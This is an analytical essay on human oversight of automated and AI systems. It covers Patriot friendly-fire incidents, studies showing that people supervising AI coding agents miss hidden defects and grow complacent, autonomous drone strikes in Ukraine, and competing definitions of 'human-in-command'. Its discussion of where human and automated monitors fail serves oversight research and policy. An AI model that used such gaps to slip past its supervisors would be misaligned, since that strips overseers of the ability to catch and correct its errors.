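The loss of the F-18 is a clearer case. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, so in practice firing required a person's approval. Then interference between radars produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare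 for a possible engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit the F-18 instead.

One order from the director had changed the rule from "do not fire without approval" to "fire unless stopped", apparently without him realising it. An Army board thought he had enough evidence after launch to end the engagement, and recommended a reprimand because he had not done so. Hawley calls the board's judgement hindsight bias. The director could have used his veto only if he had realised that he needed to.

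The causes went back years. Tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operators' training did not cover this. The Army judged Patriot a success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards cut training and used less experienced crews. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers' skills in keeping track of other aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. Hawley had warned about most of this in an unpublished paper in 1992.

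The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or loss of life. But its automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, and Patriot was operating among some 41,000 coalition flights. Its 60 batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very low error rate could lead to deaths. The board recommended more operator control. After the second shootdown, the Air Force had already gone further by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley observes that this left too little time to engage a ballistic missile, and that luckily no more came.

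### People who supervise AI agents

Programmers who use an AI coding agent can approve each command or let the agent run by itself while they watch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, move towards supervision as they gain experience. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

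Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have changed their method of oversight rather than given it up. That is plausible, since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. But a user who approves each command before it runs has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad one. The figures also cover only the interventions people made, not the errors they missed.

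In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an agent that edited the code without asking. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the checks provided, and in two it contained a defect that those checks did not reveal. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. Even so, participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

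A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second result comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the pattern fits the complacency that Hawley describes. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

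An employer or an army may struggle to detect from outside when a supervisor has stopped paying attention. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements, heart rate and breathing, and none of them reliably separated the people who caught a defect from those who missed it. Time spent on the task did. People who caught the defect spent 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. They also spent more of their time not typing, possibly because they were reading and thinking, so constant typing is not necessarily a sign of careful supervision.

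These participants had minutes rather than seconds, and they had to hand over the finished code themselves, so the study mixes supervision with final approval. A time limit would presumably have made them perform worse. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on overseeing AI for either using artificial checking tasks or offering only concepts, and this experiment used an artificial task.

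Anthropic has since stopped asking users to approve each action by default on most of its individual and team plans. From August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on those plans run by default in a mode where an automated check blocks commands that look dangerous and allows the rest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

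Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not risking their own code, but the gap is still very large. The human reviewers would also have added little to the automated check, since they refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it let through. The experiment did not test how well a person catches mistakes while watching an agent run, which is the job the new default leaves to the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

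### The case for speed with a veto

Some people defend supervision, mostly because the alternatives can be worse. Verney and Vinçotte argue that air forces will face faster opponents who are harder to tell from their surroundings, and will have to run many missions in parallel with less time for each. A fighter crew could not develop every option itself under those conditions, so Verney and Vinçotte would have AI develop the options within the rules of engagement and give the crew a veto. This would also move decisions from a few central headquarters into the cockpit, where crews could keep making them if the headquarters lost contact. Verney and Vinçotte still prefer approval in well-staffed command centres where there is more time.

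Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, make a similar distinction. Approval suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, while supervision suits actions that come too fast for a person to approve each one. Even Hawley, who has criticised the Army's use of Patriot for decades, accepts that operators could not handle a large missile salvo if they had to control every engagement. During such a salvo, a supervisor who distrusts the system and keeps interfering can be as dangerous as one who trusts it blindly.

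A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief applies the argument to computer security. Attackers now often exploit a newly disclosed software flaw within a day, while a defender's AI may have a repair ready but be waiting for a human to review it. Supervision is easier to justify here than in an air battle, because a supervisor can often undo a bad repair an hour later, so a late veto still has some value.

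The argument from speed is incomplete for weapons, because people who are too slow to approve an attack are also too slow to veto it. Both decisions require them to notice and understand the same facts. Supervision saves time only because supervisors do not examine every case, so something must direct their attention to the few that are wrong. But the Tornado and the false missile track were both labelled as threats when their crews saw them.

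Verney and Vinçotte see no evident ethical problem with supervision when the AI is "trusted and reliable". The Patriot crews trusted their system more than its reliability justified. A fighter pilot is also poorly placed to supervise a system while busy fighting. Verney and Vinçotte's work at Airbus on a future combat aircraft system gives them an interest in whether supervision is considered acceptable, but their description of the time pressure could still be accurate.

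### Changing the person's role with the situation

Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, recommend variable autonomy, in which a system's level of independence can change during use, anywhere between remote control by a person and full autonomy. For example, the drone could attack vehicles in open country under supervision, but require approval as soon as its camera detected people nearby.

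Designers then have to decide which functions can be transferred between the person and the machine, who may transfer them and when. In what Methnani and colleagues call a human-initiative system, only the person can make a transfer. In a mixed-initiative system, the machine can also hand a decision to the person or take one back. Claude Code's new default is partly mixed-initiative, because the agent returns to asking for approval after the automated check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

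Methnani and colleagues support their proposal with the example of the Apple Card, a credit card whose algorithm gave some women much lower limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator did not find unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor handling of complaints. They argue that having a person approve or watch every credit decision would take too much labour, whereas under variable autonomy a person who understands the system could take over the contested ones. That is sensible for credit, because a bank can correct a limit after a complaint, but a person wrongly attacked by a drone cannot appeal in the same way.

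With variable autonomy, the handover itself can also fail. Methnani and colleagues warn that a system cannot count on the person to respond or to be able to take control at once, and that too much information at that moment can overwhelm them. In the F-18 case, the danger is that the person in charge does not know which mode the system is in. Because the person may not respond, the designers also have to choose what happens when nobody answers. If the drone asks for approval because it has seen people but fires after 20 seconds without an answer, its request is still only an alert that gives the person 20 seconds to stop it.

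Sometimes the machine should supervise the person. Hobbs and Li describe a system on the F-16 fighter that monitors the pilot's flying and takes control only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, later than a human pilot would normally react. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up. By their count, it has saved 13 pilots since 2014. The task suits a machine because it requires constant attention and a fast reaction, followed by one standard manoeuvre. Judging whether a target is lawful requires far more interpretation.

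There is still little evidence that variable autonomy gives people better control. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) considers a team in which a robot passes morally sensitive decisions to a human and makes the others itself. Verhagen and colleagues asked a focus group of five experts how to measure whether the human had meaningful control, but did not test such a robot. The experts found it useful to measure whether responsibility could be traced to a person, partly through that person's situation awareness and performance. They also thought good results were not enough, because one has to know why the team achieved them. Verhagen and colleagues therefore propose simulated missions followed by interviews.

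Such a test would have to include the decisions the robot doesn't hand over to the human. If the robot doesn't recognise that a choice is morally sensitive, for instance because it mistakes a trapped person for furniture, it never hands the choice over, and the human has no reason to ask for it.

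## Human-out-of-the-loop: the system acts without supervision

A human-out-of-the-loop system makes every decision itself once it is running. The drone from the earlier example would search the open country, classify what it found and attack, while the people who launched it waited to see whether it came back.

"Human-out-of-the-loop" can mean three things. A system may be unreachable, because it has no radio link or an enemy is jamming it. It may be unattended, meaning a person could stop it but nobody is watching, as when a programmer leaves an AI agent to work overnight. Or it may be self-started, meaning no person set its goal or switched it on.

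In nearly all real cases, people start the system but then cannot reach it or leave it unattended, though public discussion often suggests a machine that starts itself. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026) reports that after a Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, the head of the city's air defence warned that we would soon be living in a "Terminator" film. But the same Ukrainian investigators who believe the drone chose its final target say Russian operators had told it where to fly. Similarly, in civil use, a driverless taxi may have nobody supervising it, but a passenger chose the destination.

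If a system is running unattended, an army can restore supervision by putting an operator back at the console, but if operators cannot reach the system after launch, the army can only change what people do beforehand.

### What the United States counts as autonomous

The Pentagon's 2023 directive, quoted by DefenseScoop (2023), defines an "autonomous weapon system" as a weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. The definition expressly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. It is almost the same as the 2012 definition, but the Pentagon dropped the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

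This definition depends on what the weapon can do, whereas "out of the loop" describes what people are doing while it runs. A Patriot battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon system whether or not anybody is at the console. An attentive supervisor is on the loop, but if the supervisor leaves and nobody takes over, the battery is running with humans out of the loop.

A weapon can also be out of the loop without counting as autonomous under US policy. Nobody supervises a buried mine, but the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or cyber systems.

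People inside and outside the Pentagon have misread its policy on autonomous weapons. A former official whose office rewrote the policy recalls in *War on the Rocks* that advocacy groups seemed to think the department was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited. In 2026 the White House ordered another review of the directive in a memorandum. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

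A weapon can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate four functions: mobility, navigation, targeting and the trigger. A precision-guided bomb moves and detonates by itself, but a person picks its target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun detects targets with motion sensors but, in their account, does not fire by itself. A person is out of the loop for an attack only if software both picks the target and triggers the weapon.

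### Where real weapons fall

Weapons that can do both have existed for half a century, according to a 2026 paper by ARI, a US policy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions. The paper's examples are the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system, Patriot, and loitering munitions such as Harpy, which circle over an area until they find a target. Air defence systems usually have a crew who can stop them, so they are human-on-the-loop as long as the crew is paying attention.

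| System | After activation | Person's place | Autonomous under the US definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Whoever touches it sets it off | Out of the loop | Not covered |
| Patriot in automatic mode, with an attentive crew | Fires unless an operator halts it | On the loop | Yes |
| Patriot in automatic mode, unattended | Fires, though somebody could have halted it | Out of the loop | Yes |
| Harpy | Attacks any radar it detects in its area | Out of the loop, unless an operator can call it off | Yes |
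| Drone that loses its link and continues to a vehicle the pilot had marked | Completes the approved attack | In the loop | No |
| Drone that loses its link and finds a new vehicle | Attacks a target nobody approved | Out of the loop | Yes |

The drones in the last two rows may look identical. An earlier version of the Department of Defense's directive made the same distinction between them. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost its link, it was not allowed to select targets that no authorised operator had chosen. But a software update can move a drone from one row to the other. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that armed forces write their rules for a piece of hardware and then keep that hardware for years, while an update a week later may greatly expand what it can do.

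### The test near Bakhmut

The best-known claim that unsupervised drones have killed soldiers comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported his account of a test two years earlier. He said ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in "Terminator mode", with no video feed or control link, to attack whatever they found in a chosen area. Operators then sent other drones to check, and found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, his company has not repeated the trial.

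Later reports add commentary but no further evidence. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian state, says that Kokhanovskyy's statements are still the only evidence. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and, according to Small Wars Journal, is unlikely to, because Ukraine officially fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. By November, however, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) was stating as fact in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the swarm had killed at least two combatants, linking to the same New Scientist article.

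The claim is plausible. Flying without a live link had already become fairly common in Ukraine, so the new step was to let software choose the targets. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in a successful test, but he was describing something that the defence ministry's current rules forbid, so he seems unlikely to have invented it. Even if his account is accurate, nobody watched the attack, so the later flights could show what the drones had hit but not whether, for example, one of the soldiers had been trying to surrender.

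### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The Russian case has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026, a small winged Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) are both based on a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Ukrainian investigators believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software would pick out a target such as a propane tank. It failed to get around a building and exploded.

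The investigators examined this drone and others that had struck the city. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. About six flew together on 6 July, and none transmitted radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and are common in robotics.

None of this proves that software chose the target. A drone can fly to programmed coordinates without an antenna, and its camera and computer may only keep it on course by comparing the ground with stored pictures. The investigators also found such pictures on a module. The most important evidence is the code, which Ukrainian experts said showed the kinds of objects the system had learned to recognise and attack. These experts work for one side in the war, and the newspaper's photographs show modules from two other drones, not the wreckage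 of the one that killed the three people. Still, Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, so this claim has more independent support than the Bakhmut claim.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting causing civilian deaths. The drone missed its target, as one flying to fixed coordinates might also have done, so the deaths do not show that software mistook people for a target. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) uses a label that can obscure the human role in the attack. By the investigators' account, a person had chosen a petrol station in a city, where civilians were likely to be.

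Ukraine is running similar experiments. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently, though Meduza knew of no reported deaths. Until now, both sides have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator has already chosen.

A third case concerns software that may never have been used in combat. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a small group of Russian freelancers used the company's coding agent to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), the onboard model could select targets, including a "person" class, and trigger a detonation without human involvement. The group had trained a classifier on captured battlefield footage to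 sort targets into friendly and enemy, with Russian equipment listed as friendly and no category for civilians. The developers said they had Russian state funding, but Anthropic could not verify this.

### Why armed forces remove the supervisor

Jamming is the most common reason for letting a system act without supervision. A drone that needs a person's approval can't attack if the enemy cuts its link. ARI considers this the best operational case for autonomy, because the alternative is a machine that stops working mid-mission. The former Pentagon official in War on the Rocks likewise argues that electronic warfare in Ukraine has made AI-enabled weapons necessary. Radio silence may also protect a drone's operators. The Russian freelancers' project included software to find enemy operators by their control links, and a drone that transmits nothing doesn't reveal their location.

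Another reason is reaction time. In the earlier example, a supervisor's veto took 14 seconds to arrive. If a ship detects a missile 10 seconds before impact, a crew that took as long to react could neither approve nor veto an interception in time.

An army that launches 1,000 drones at once would also need 200 people to supervise them, if each person could look after five. ARI adds that sensors now produce more data than any staff can sort through, and cites the Defense Science Board on how autonomy could keep more soldiers out of danger.

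A shortage of supervisors is the weakest of these reasons because an army can train more people or launch fewer drones, but neither would let it supervise a drone that has lost its communications link.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor who studies AI and war, doubts that supervision is worth much. He told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. He also said that a country fighting for its existence will use whatever means it has. An army would lose little by dropping review if every review were a formality, but the experiments on approval showed that some reviewers do catch errors.

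ARI itself draws the opposite conclusion from the military case. Autonomy is most useful in the situations where a mistake is hardest to stop. Image-recognition software learns from examples, and its accuracy can drop without warning when the surroundings change. A model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, to use ARI's example, would do badly over Germany or Russia. An enemy can also deceive the software. A supervisor who sees a drone attack a tractor can call off the rest of the swarm, but if nobody can reach the drones, they may all make the same mistake.

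### An exception for missile defence

Verney and Vinçotte would normally give a fighter crew a veto, but they accept unsupervised operation in missile defence and other very intense fighting, where events move too fast for people to exercise sound judgement. A crew member who can only guess adds nothing to safety and may let a missile through. Verney and Vinçotte would therefore let software take over for a limited time, in a situation defined beforehand, after a vetted design process and extensive simulation.

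They would also allow only rule-based software in this role. ARI explains that Aegis and Patriot follow written if-then instructions, so engineers can trace why a given input led to a given output, which they often cannot do with a trained neural network. Written rules can still be wrong, as they were for the Tornado, but investigators could find the criteria that had misclassified it.

The time limit seems just as important, because when the F-18 was lost, a Patriot battery was still in automatic mode even though no missile was coming.

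Speed alone, however, does not justify removing human supervision, because someone who is too slow to stop the first mistaken shot may still prevent the second. The earlier version of the US directive allowed supervised systems to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to handle, but did not let them select people as targets. Under such a rule, software can fire without waiting for approval while a person watches and can switch it off.

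Verney and Vinçotte's exception would not easily cover the Bakhmut drones either. Soldiers and a truck move much more slowly than a missile. The software also has to tell them apart from other people and vehicles, which is much harder than recognising an incoming missile in an empty sky.

### Nobody judges the particular target

The basic objection to these weapons is that nobody considers the specific person or object before the weapon attacks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators in the Zaporizhzhia strike "selected a target category, not a victim". Developers train the software to recognize propane tanks in general, but nobody shows it the tank it will attack or checks who is standing nearby.

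The usual reply is that people still decided to launch. Someone chose the petrol station, and someone sent ten quadcopters to a particular piece of ground near Bakhmut. Some lawyers therefore argue that whoever deploys such a weapon remains responsible for what it does and for the precautions taken beforehand.

The reply is factually correct, and it counts against describing these drones as machines that went to war by themselves. But it does not answer the objection, which concerns what happens after launch. Civilians can arrive at a petrol station while the drone is on its way. Whether limits set before launch can make up for this is a separate dispute.

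A weapon could be built to stop when something goes wrong. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the 2012 US directive required a system to break off an attack or request further instructions if it could not complete the attack as its operators intended. A drone whose communications are jammed cannot request instructions, so it has to break off, and it will do so only if its software detects the problem. If the software has mistaken a tractor for an armoured vehicle, it may not detect any problem.

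The lack of a link also makes mistakes harder to find afterwards. Small Wars Journal notes that such a drone may leave no video or operator's log to check whether an attack was lawful. Kokhanovskyy said that everything the drones found in the area would be dead, but it took a second flight to learn that they had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

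## Human-in-command: a person decides whether and how the system is used

Even in Kokhanovskyy's account of the Bakhmut test, somebody chose where the quadcopters would search. Human-in-command is a name for that role.

The term "human-in-command" came from outside the debate about weapons. In European policy it goes back to at least 2017, when it had more to do with jobs and hospitals. Writers have since given it contradictory meanings.

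### The 2017 opinion

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the EU's institutions and brings together employers, workers and other civil society groups. On 31 May 2017 it adopted the opinion *Artificial Intelligence* by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. The opinion identified eleven areas of concern, including privacy, jobs, warfare and superintelligence, and recommended a human-in-command approach to AI in general. Under this approach, people should develop AI responsibly, safely and usefully, and machines should "remain machines" that people control at all times.

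Catelijne Muller, who led the work on the opinion, said in an EESC statement that by human-in-command she meant more than technical control. People should also decide "if, when and how" to use AI in daily life, including which tasks to hand over and whether they want AI to provide care or make medical decisions.

A system can meet one half of this formula without meeting the other. Keeping control at all times suggests that somebody can step in while the system is running, but people can decide if, when and how to use it once, in advance, and then leave it alone. The committee did not explain what should happen in that case.

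The EESC also applied the term to both individual jobs and superintelligence. In its passages on work, human-in-command means that an employee who works alongside AI keeps enough autonomy and control in the job, and the EESC wanted workers to help develop such systems for that reason. It then recommended the same approach to superintelligence, just after mentioning experts who want a kill switch for AI that has escaped control. According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, Muller added that a machine may make a decision only if a human "in command" can explain the reasons for it, and that where the risk is high, people should decide themselves, perhaps with a machine's help.

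The opinion supported the call by Human Rights Watch and others for a ban on autonomous weapons systems, as PAX's *Keeping Control* (2021), a report on European countries' positions, also records. This suggests that the committee did not think a commander's decision to launch such a weapon was enough to make it acceptable, although the opinion does not connect the ban with the human-in-command approach.

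The phrase had so many meanings that people who disagreed with each other could use it. When the committee later adopted a "pro-worker" opinion on AI, a member of its employers' group presented a counter-opinion and used the human-in-command principle to argue for competitiveness, as the EESC reports.

### The expert group's definition

In March 2018 the European Commission announced an expert group on AI, and EU Reporter quoted Muller as saying that the plan fully took up her committee's requests, including a European ethical code. The EESC (2019) repeated its human-in-command formula in a position paper in January 2019, while the group was revising its draft guidelines. The group very likely took the phrase from the committee, though this evidence doesn't prove it.

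Smuha (2019), who coordinated the expert group, describes how the guidelines were written in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group's 52 experts came from 28 countries. They published a draft in December 2018, received comments from more than 500 contributors, and issued the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines were voluntary, unlike the AI Act that the EU passed later.

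The guidelines' section on *Human Agency and Oversight* offers three approaches to oversight. Human-in-the-loop is the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, which the group considered in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". This wording would cover a person with a veto as well as one whose approval the system needs. The group's human-on-the-loop, as described earlier, combines intervention during design with monitoring. Its human-in-command has five parts:

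- overseeing the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects;
- deciding when and how to use the system in a particular situation;
- deciding not to use it there;
- setting how much discretion people have while it is in use;
- ensuring that somebody can override a decision it has made.

Overall activity matters because a system can do harm that is invisible in any single decision. A recruitment program may reject each candidate for a defensible reason and still leave a firm with hardly any women. In the drone example, a ministry that compared 300 flights might find that drones had hit tractors on 12 of them, a pattern that no single operator would have seen.

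The commander decides whether, when and how to use the drone. He can also create roles for other people by setting levels of discretion. For example, he might require an operator's approval for every attack near a village but only monitoring in open country. The operator is then in the loop near the village and on the loop in open country, while the commander is in command throughout.

A system that nobody can override can still have a human in command, because the guidelines present the last three parts, the override among them, as things the role can include. If the override were required, somebody would always have to be on the loop, and a drone without a radio link could never have a human in command.

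Methnani and colleagues read the guidelines in a similar way. They argue that people keep some oversight of a simple machine even when they are out of the loop, because they know how it will behave, but an AI system may behave unexpectedly. They see human-in-command as the answer. People define the conditions for governing, operating and using the system, and decide how to evaluate it and what sanctions should follow. People can do all of this before the system starts or after it stops.

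### Rival definitions

*Human agency and oversight* (Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues, 2023), a white paper for the testing and certification company SGS, gives the term almost the opposite meaning. It arranges human involvement by degree of automation and puts human-in-command at the least automated end, below human-in-the-loop. The person takes an active part in every decision and has a very heavy workload. The paper's main example is a calculator, which does nothing until the user enters an operation. The pilot of a drone that worked like this would steer it, identify the vehicle and fire the missile.

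Some of their other examples fit less well. Someone who translates a letter with an app decides whether and when to use the app, but the app chooses every word. That person has made all the decisions only if "translate this letter" counts as a single decision. By that count, a commander who orders a drone to destroy the vehicles in a valley has also made all the decisions. Much of the disagreement with the expert group is therefore about what counts as one decision. Kopeinik and colleagues also write that people in command supervise a system's operation and its deployment status, which is closer to the expert group's meaning. They acknowledge that the terminology of human oversight is vague and inconsistent.

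Küsters and Conradie do not define human-in-command, but their category of human-over-the-loop comes closest. In it, a person commands the AI to perform a task, or gives feedback afterwards to change what it does in future. Küsters and Conradie reproduce a diagram of human-AI systems by Singh and Szajnfarber, who also place people and machines in, on, over, along and under the loop. "Over the loop" would cover a commander who launches a drone and an analyst who corrects its software after a bad strike. It leaves out the ability to refuse to use the system and oversight of the system's effects on society.

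In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose classifying human oversight by the person's causal role instead of by a spatial metaphor. A person is in the loop if the process can produce no output without them, and on the loop if it runs by default but they can change it. Setting limits beforehand, as a person in command does, then counts as an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop. Their example is a car that brakes in an emergency, too fast for anyone to intervene, but lets a person adjust how sensitive the braking is.

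Baum and Laux count setting a system's limits as human-in-command only if the person can revise those limits after seeing how the system behaved. Otherwise, setting limits is part of design. A commander who flies the same kind of drone every day meets this condition, because he can change tomorrow's area after seeing today's strikes. If a drone destroys itself on its only flight, whether he meets it depends on whether "the system" means that one drone or the whole stock.

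Baum and Laux acknowledge that anticipatory control cannot alter an individual decision. A supervisor's stop button is meant to do that, so calling both the supervisor and the person who exercises anticipatory control "on the loop" obscures a large practical difference. Their scheme is still useful for showing that one person can have several roles. For example, a driver may have to confirm each lane change, be free to override the car's choice of route, and have set the braking sensitivity the day before.

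### Command and control in the armed forces

Armed forces distinguished command from control long before AI became a concern. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian military doctrine, which gives command five elements: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower, covering authority over part of what other units do and responsibility for putting orders into effect. For example, a brigade commander exercises command when ordering a company to keep enemy armour from crossing a river, while an officer who directs the company's fire during the attack exercises control.

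Many Western armed forces, and NATO as a whole, say they practise mission command. The commander states an intent, which covers the operation's purpose and desired result, and sets how much risk is acceptable. Subordinates then choose the means and are expected to use their initiative when circumstances change. The idea goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, which called it *Auftragstaktik*. Australian doctrine summarises this as "what not how", although a statement of intent usually includes an outline of the method. Research cited by Hepworth and colleagues found considerable differences in how armies apply mission command.

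Under mission command, the person in command in the military sense may not be the person in command in the European sense. If the company commander decides that a drone is the best way to hold the river crossing, the brigade commander still has military command and will answer for the operation, but may not know about the drone. The company commander decided when and how to use it, as the expert group's definition requires. The better an army practises mission command, the further down the chain of command this decision tends to move.

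One could also treat the drone itself as the subordinate that receives an aim and chooses the means. Hepworth and colleagues expect humans to move from controlling robots towards commanding them as robots become more autonomous, and propose "meaningful human command" as a better standard than meaningful human control. But they think several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

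One difficulty is that mission command depends on subordinates who share their commander's understanding of an order's purpose and can reassess the situation on the spot. A lieutenant at the river knows that the purpose is to stop the enemy from crossing, so he will probably hold his fire if the tanks turn back. The drone is programmed to attack armoured vehicles, and a retreating tank is still an armoured vehicle. Its designers could add a rule for retreating tanks, but they might forget other cases, which the lieutenant could handle without a rule.

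### Two loops in one mission

The table shows where each meaning puts the person in relation to the drone's OODA cycle.

| Source or meaning | Place in relation to the drone's cycle | In the drone example |
|---|---|---|
| EESC, "if, when and how" | Before any cycle | The public and its representatives decide whether drones may choose targets at all |
| Expert group | Before and after; possibly an override at the decide or act stage | The commander chooses the area and hours, and the ministry reviews the results |
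| Kopeinik and colleagues | Inside, taking part in every decision | The pilot identifies each vehicle and fires |
| Methnani and colleagues | Before and after | Officials set the conditions of use, and decide how to evaluate strikes and punish misuse |
| Military command | Before, and during if communications allow | The brigade commander sets the aim and follows the battle |
| Mission command | Before, through a subordinate who chooses the means | The company commander decides to use the drone |

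The person in command mostly works outside the drone's cycle, except in the white paper by Kopeinik and colleagues. A commander who launches a drone has his own, slower cycle. He observes through intelligence reports, orients himself by working out what the enemy is likely to do, decides to use a drone and acts by launching it. The drone then runs through its cycle six times, once for each vehicle, while the commander is still at his act stage. When it returns, he observes the results and may decide differently the next day.

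The same flight can therefore be both human-in-command and human-out-of-the-loop, because the first term describes who decided to use the weapon and the second describes what people do while it runs. An army that uses the first term and a critic who uses the second may both be right.

If the commander adds an operator who must approve each attack, the flight becomes human-in-the-loop, but the commander's role stays the same. A system can also have an operator without a commander. Suppose an army puts sensors along a road that automatically launch a drone whenever they detect heavy vehicles, and an operator approves or refuses each attack. A human is in the loop, but nobody decided to use the drone on that occasion. Somebody decided to install the sensors, perhaps months earlier, but only a generous reading of the expert group's definition would count that as deciding about the particular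 situation.

The four labels cannot be steps on one scale, although writers often arrange them that way. Annett and Giordano rank systems in five levels of autonomy. At the fourth, a system selects and carries out actions within a defined mission, and people have "upstream authority in design and authorization". But a commander also has that authority at the first level, where software only gathers data and makes recommendations. It is more noticeable at the fourth level because people have given up the other kinds of authority.

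The label also doesn't show how much a commander has left to the machine. A drone that may search one square kilometre for ten minutes and one that may roam a province for a week are both human-in-command and human-out-of-the-loop.

### A hospital that chooses when to use a diagnostic system

Medical decisions were among Muller's examples. Suppose a hospital buys software that reads mammograms. The hospital's managers decide to use it for routine screening but not for patients with symptoms, to review its performance regularly, and to withdraw it if the results are poor. They meet the expert group's definition, but their decisions don't determine who, if anyone, will look at a particular woman's scan.

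The hospital's managers would be in command whichever way they chose to use the software. They could keep a radiologist in the loop, as Baum and Laux describe, with software that flags likely abnormalities and a radiologist who reviews the image, considers the patient's history and decides whether more tests are needed. They could put the radiologist on the loop by letting the software send out its own results unless a radiologist stopped them within a day. Or they could leave the radiologist out of the loop by letting the software clear scans that look normal without anybody checking.

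If nobody checks each scan the software clears, the managers can see errors only as a pattern. Suppose the software clears 1,000 scans a month and misses a cancer in two of them. A radiologist rereads a random 200 and makes no mistakes. In about 64 per cent of months, this audit would miss both cancers. Over a year it would find about five of the 24, which might well persuade the managers to withdraw the software. The audit would not help the other 19 women, although later patients would benefit. Baum and Laux call this kind of periodic review "asynchronous", because it can correct what the system does in future but comes too late for decisions that have already taken effect.

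The managers' command may also conflict with the radiologist's. Under the EESC's account of work, she should keep enough autonomy and control in her job. If the managers require her to use the software and to get through 40 flagged scans an hour, she is in the loop but has little command of her work. The hospital would then meet the expert group's definition of human-in-command but not the definition the EESC applied to employees.

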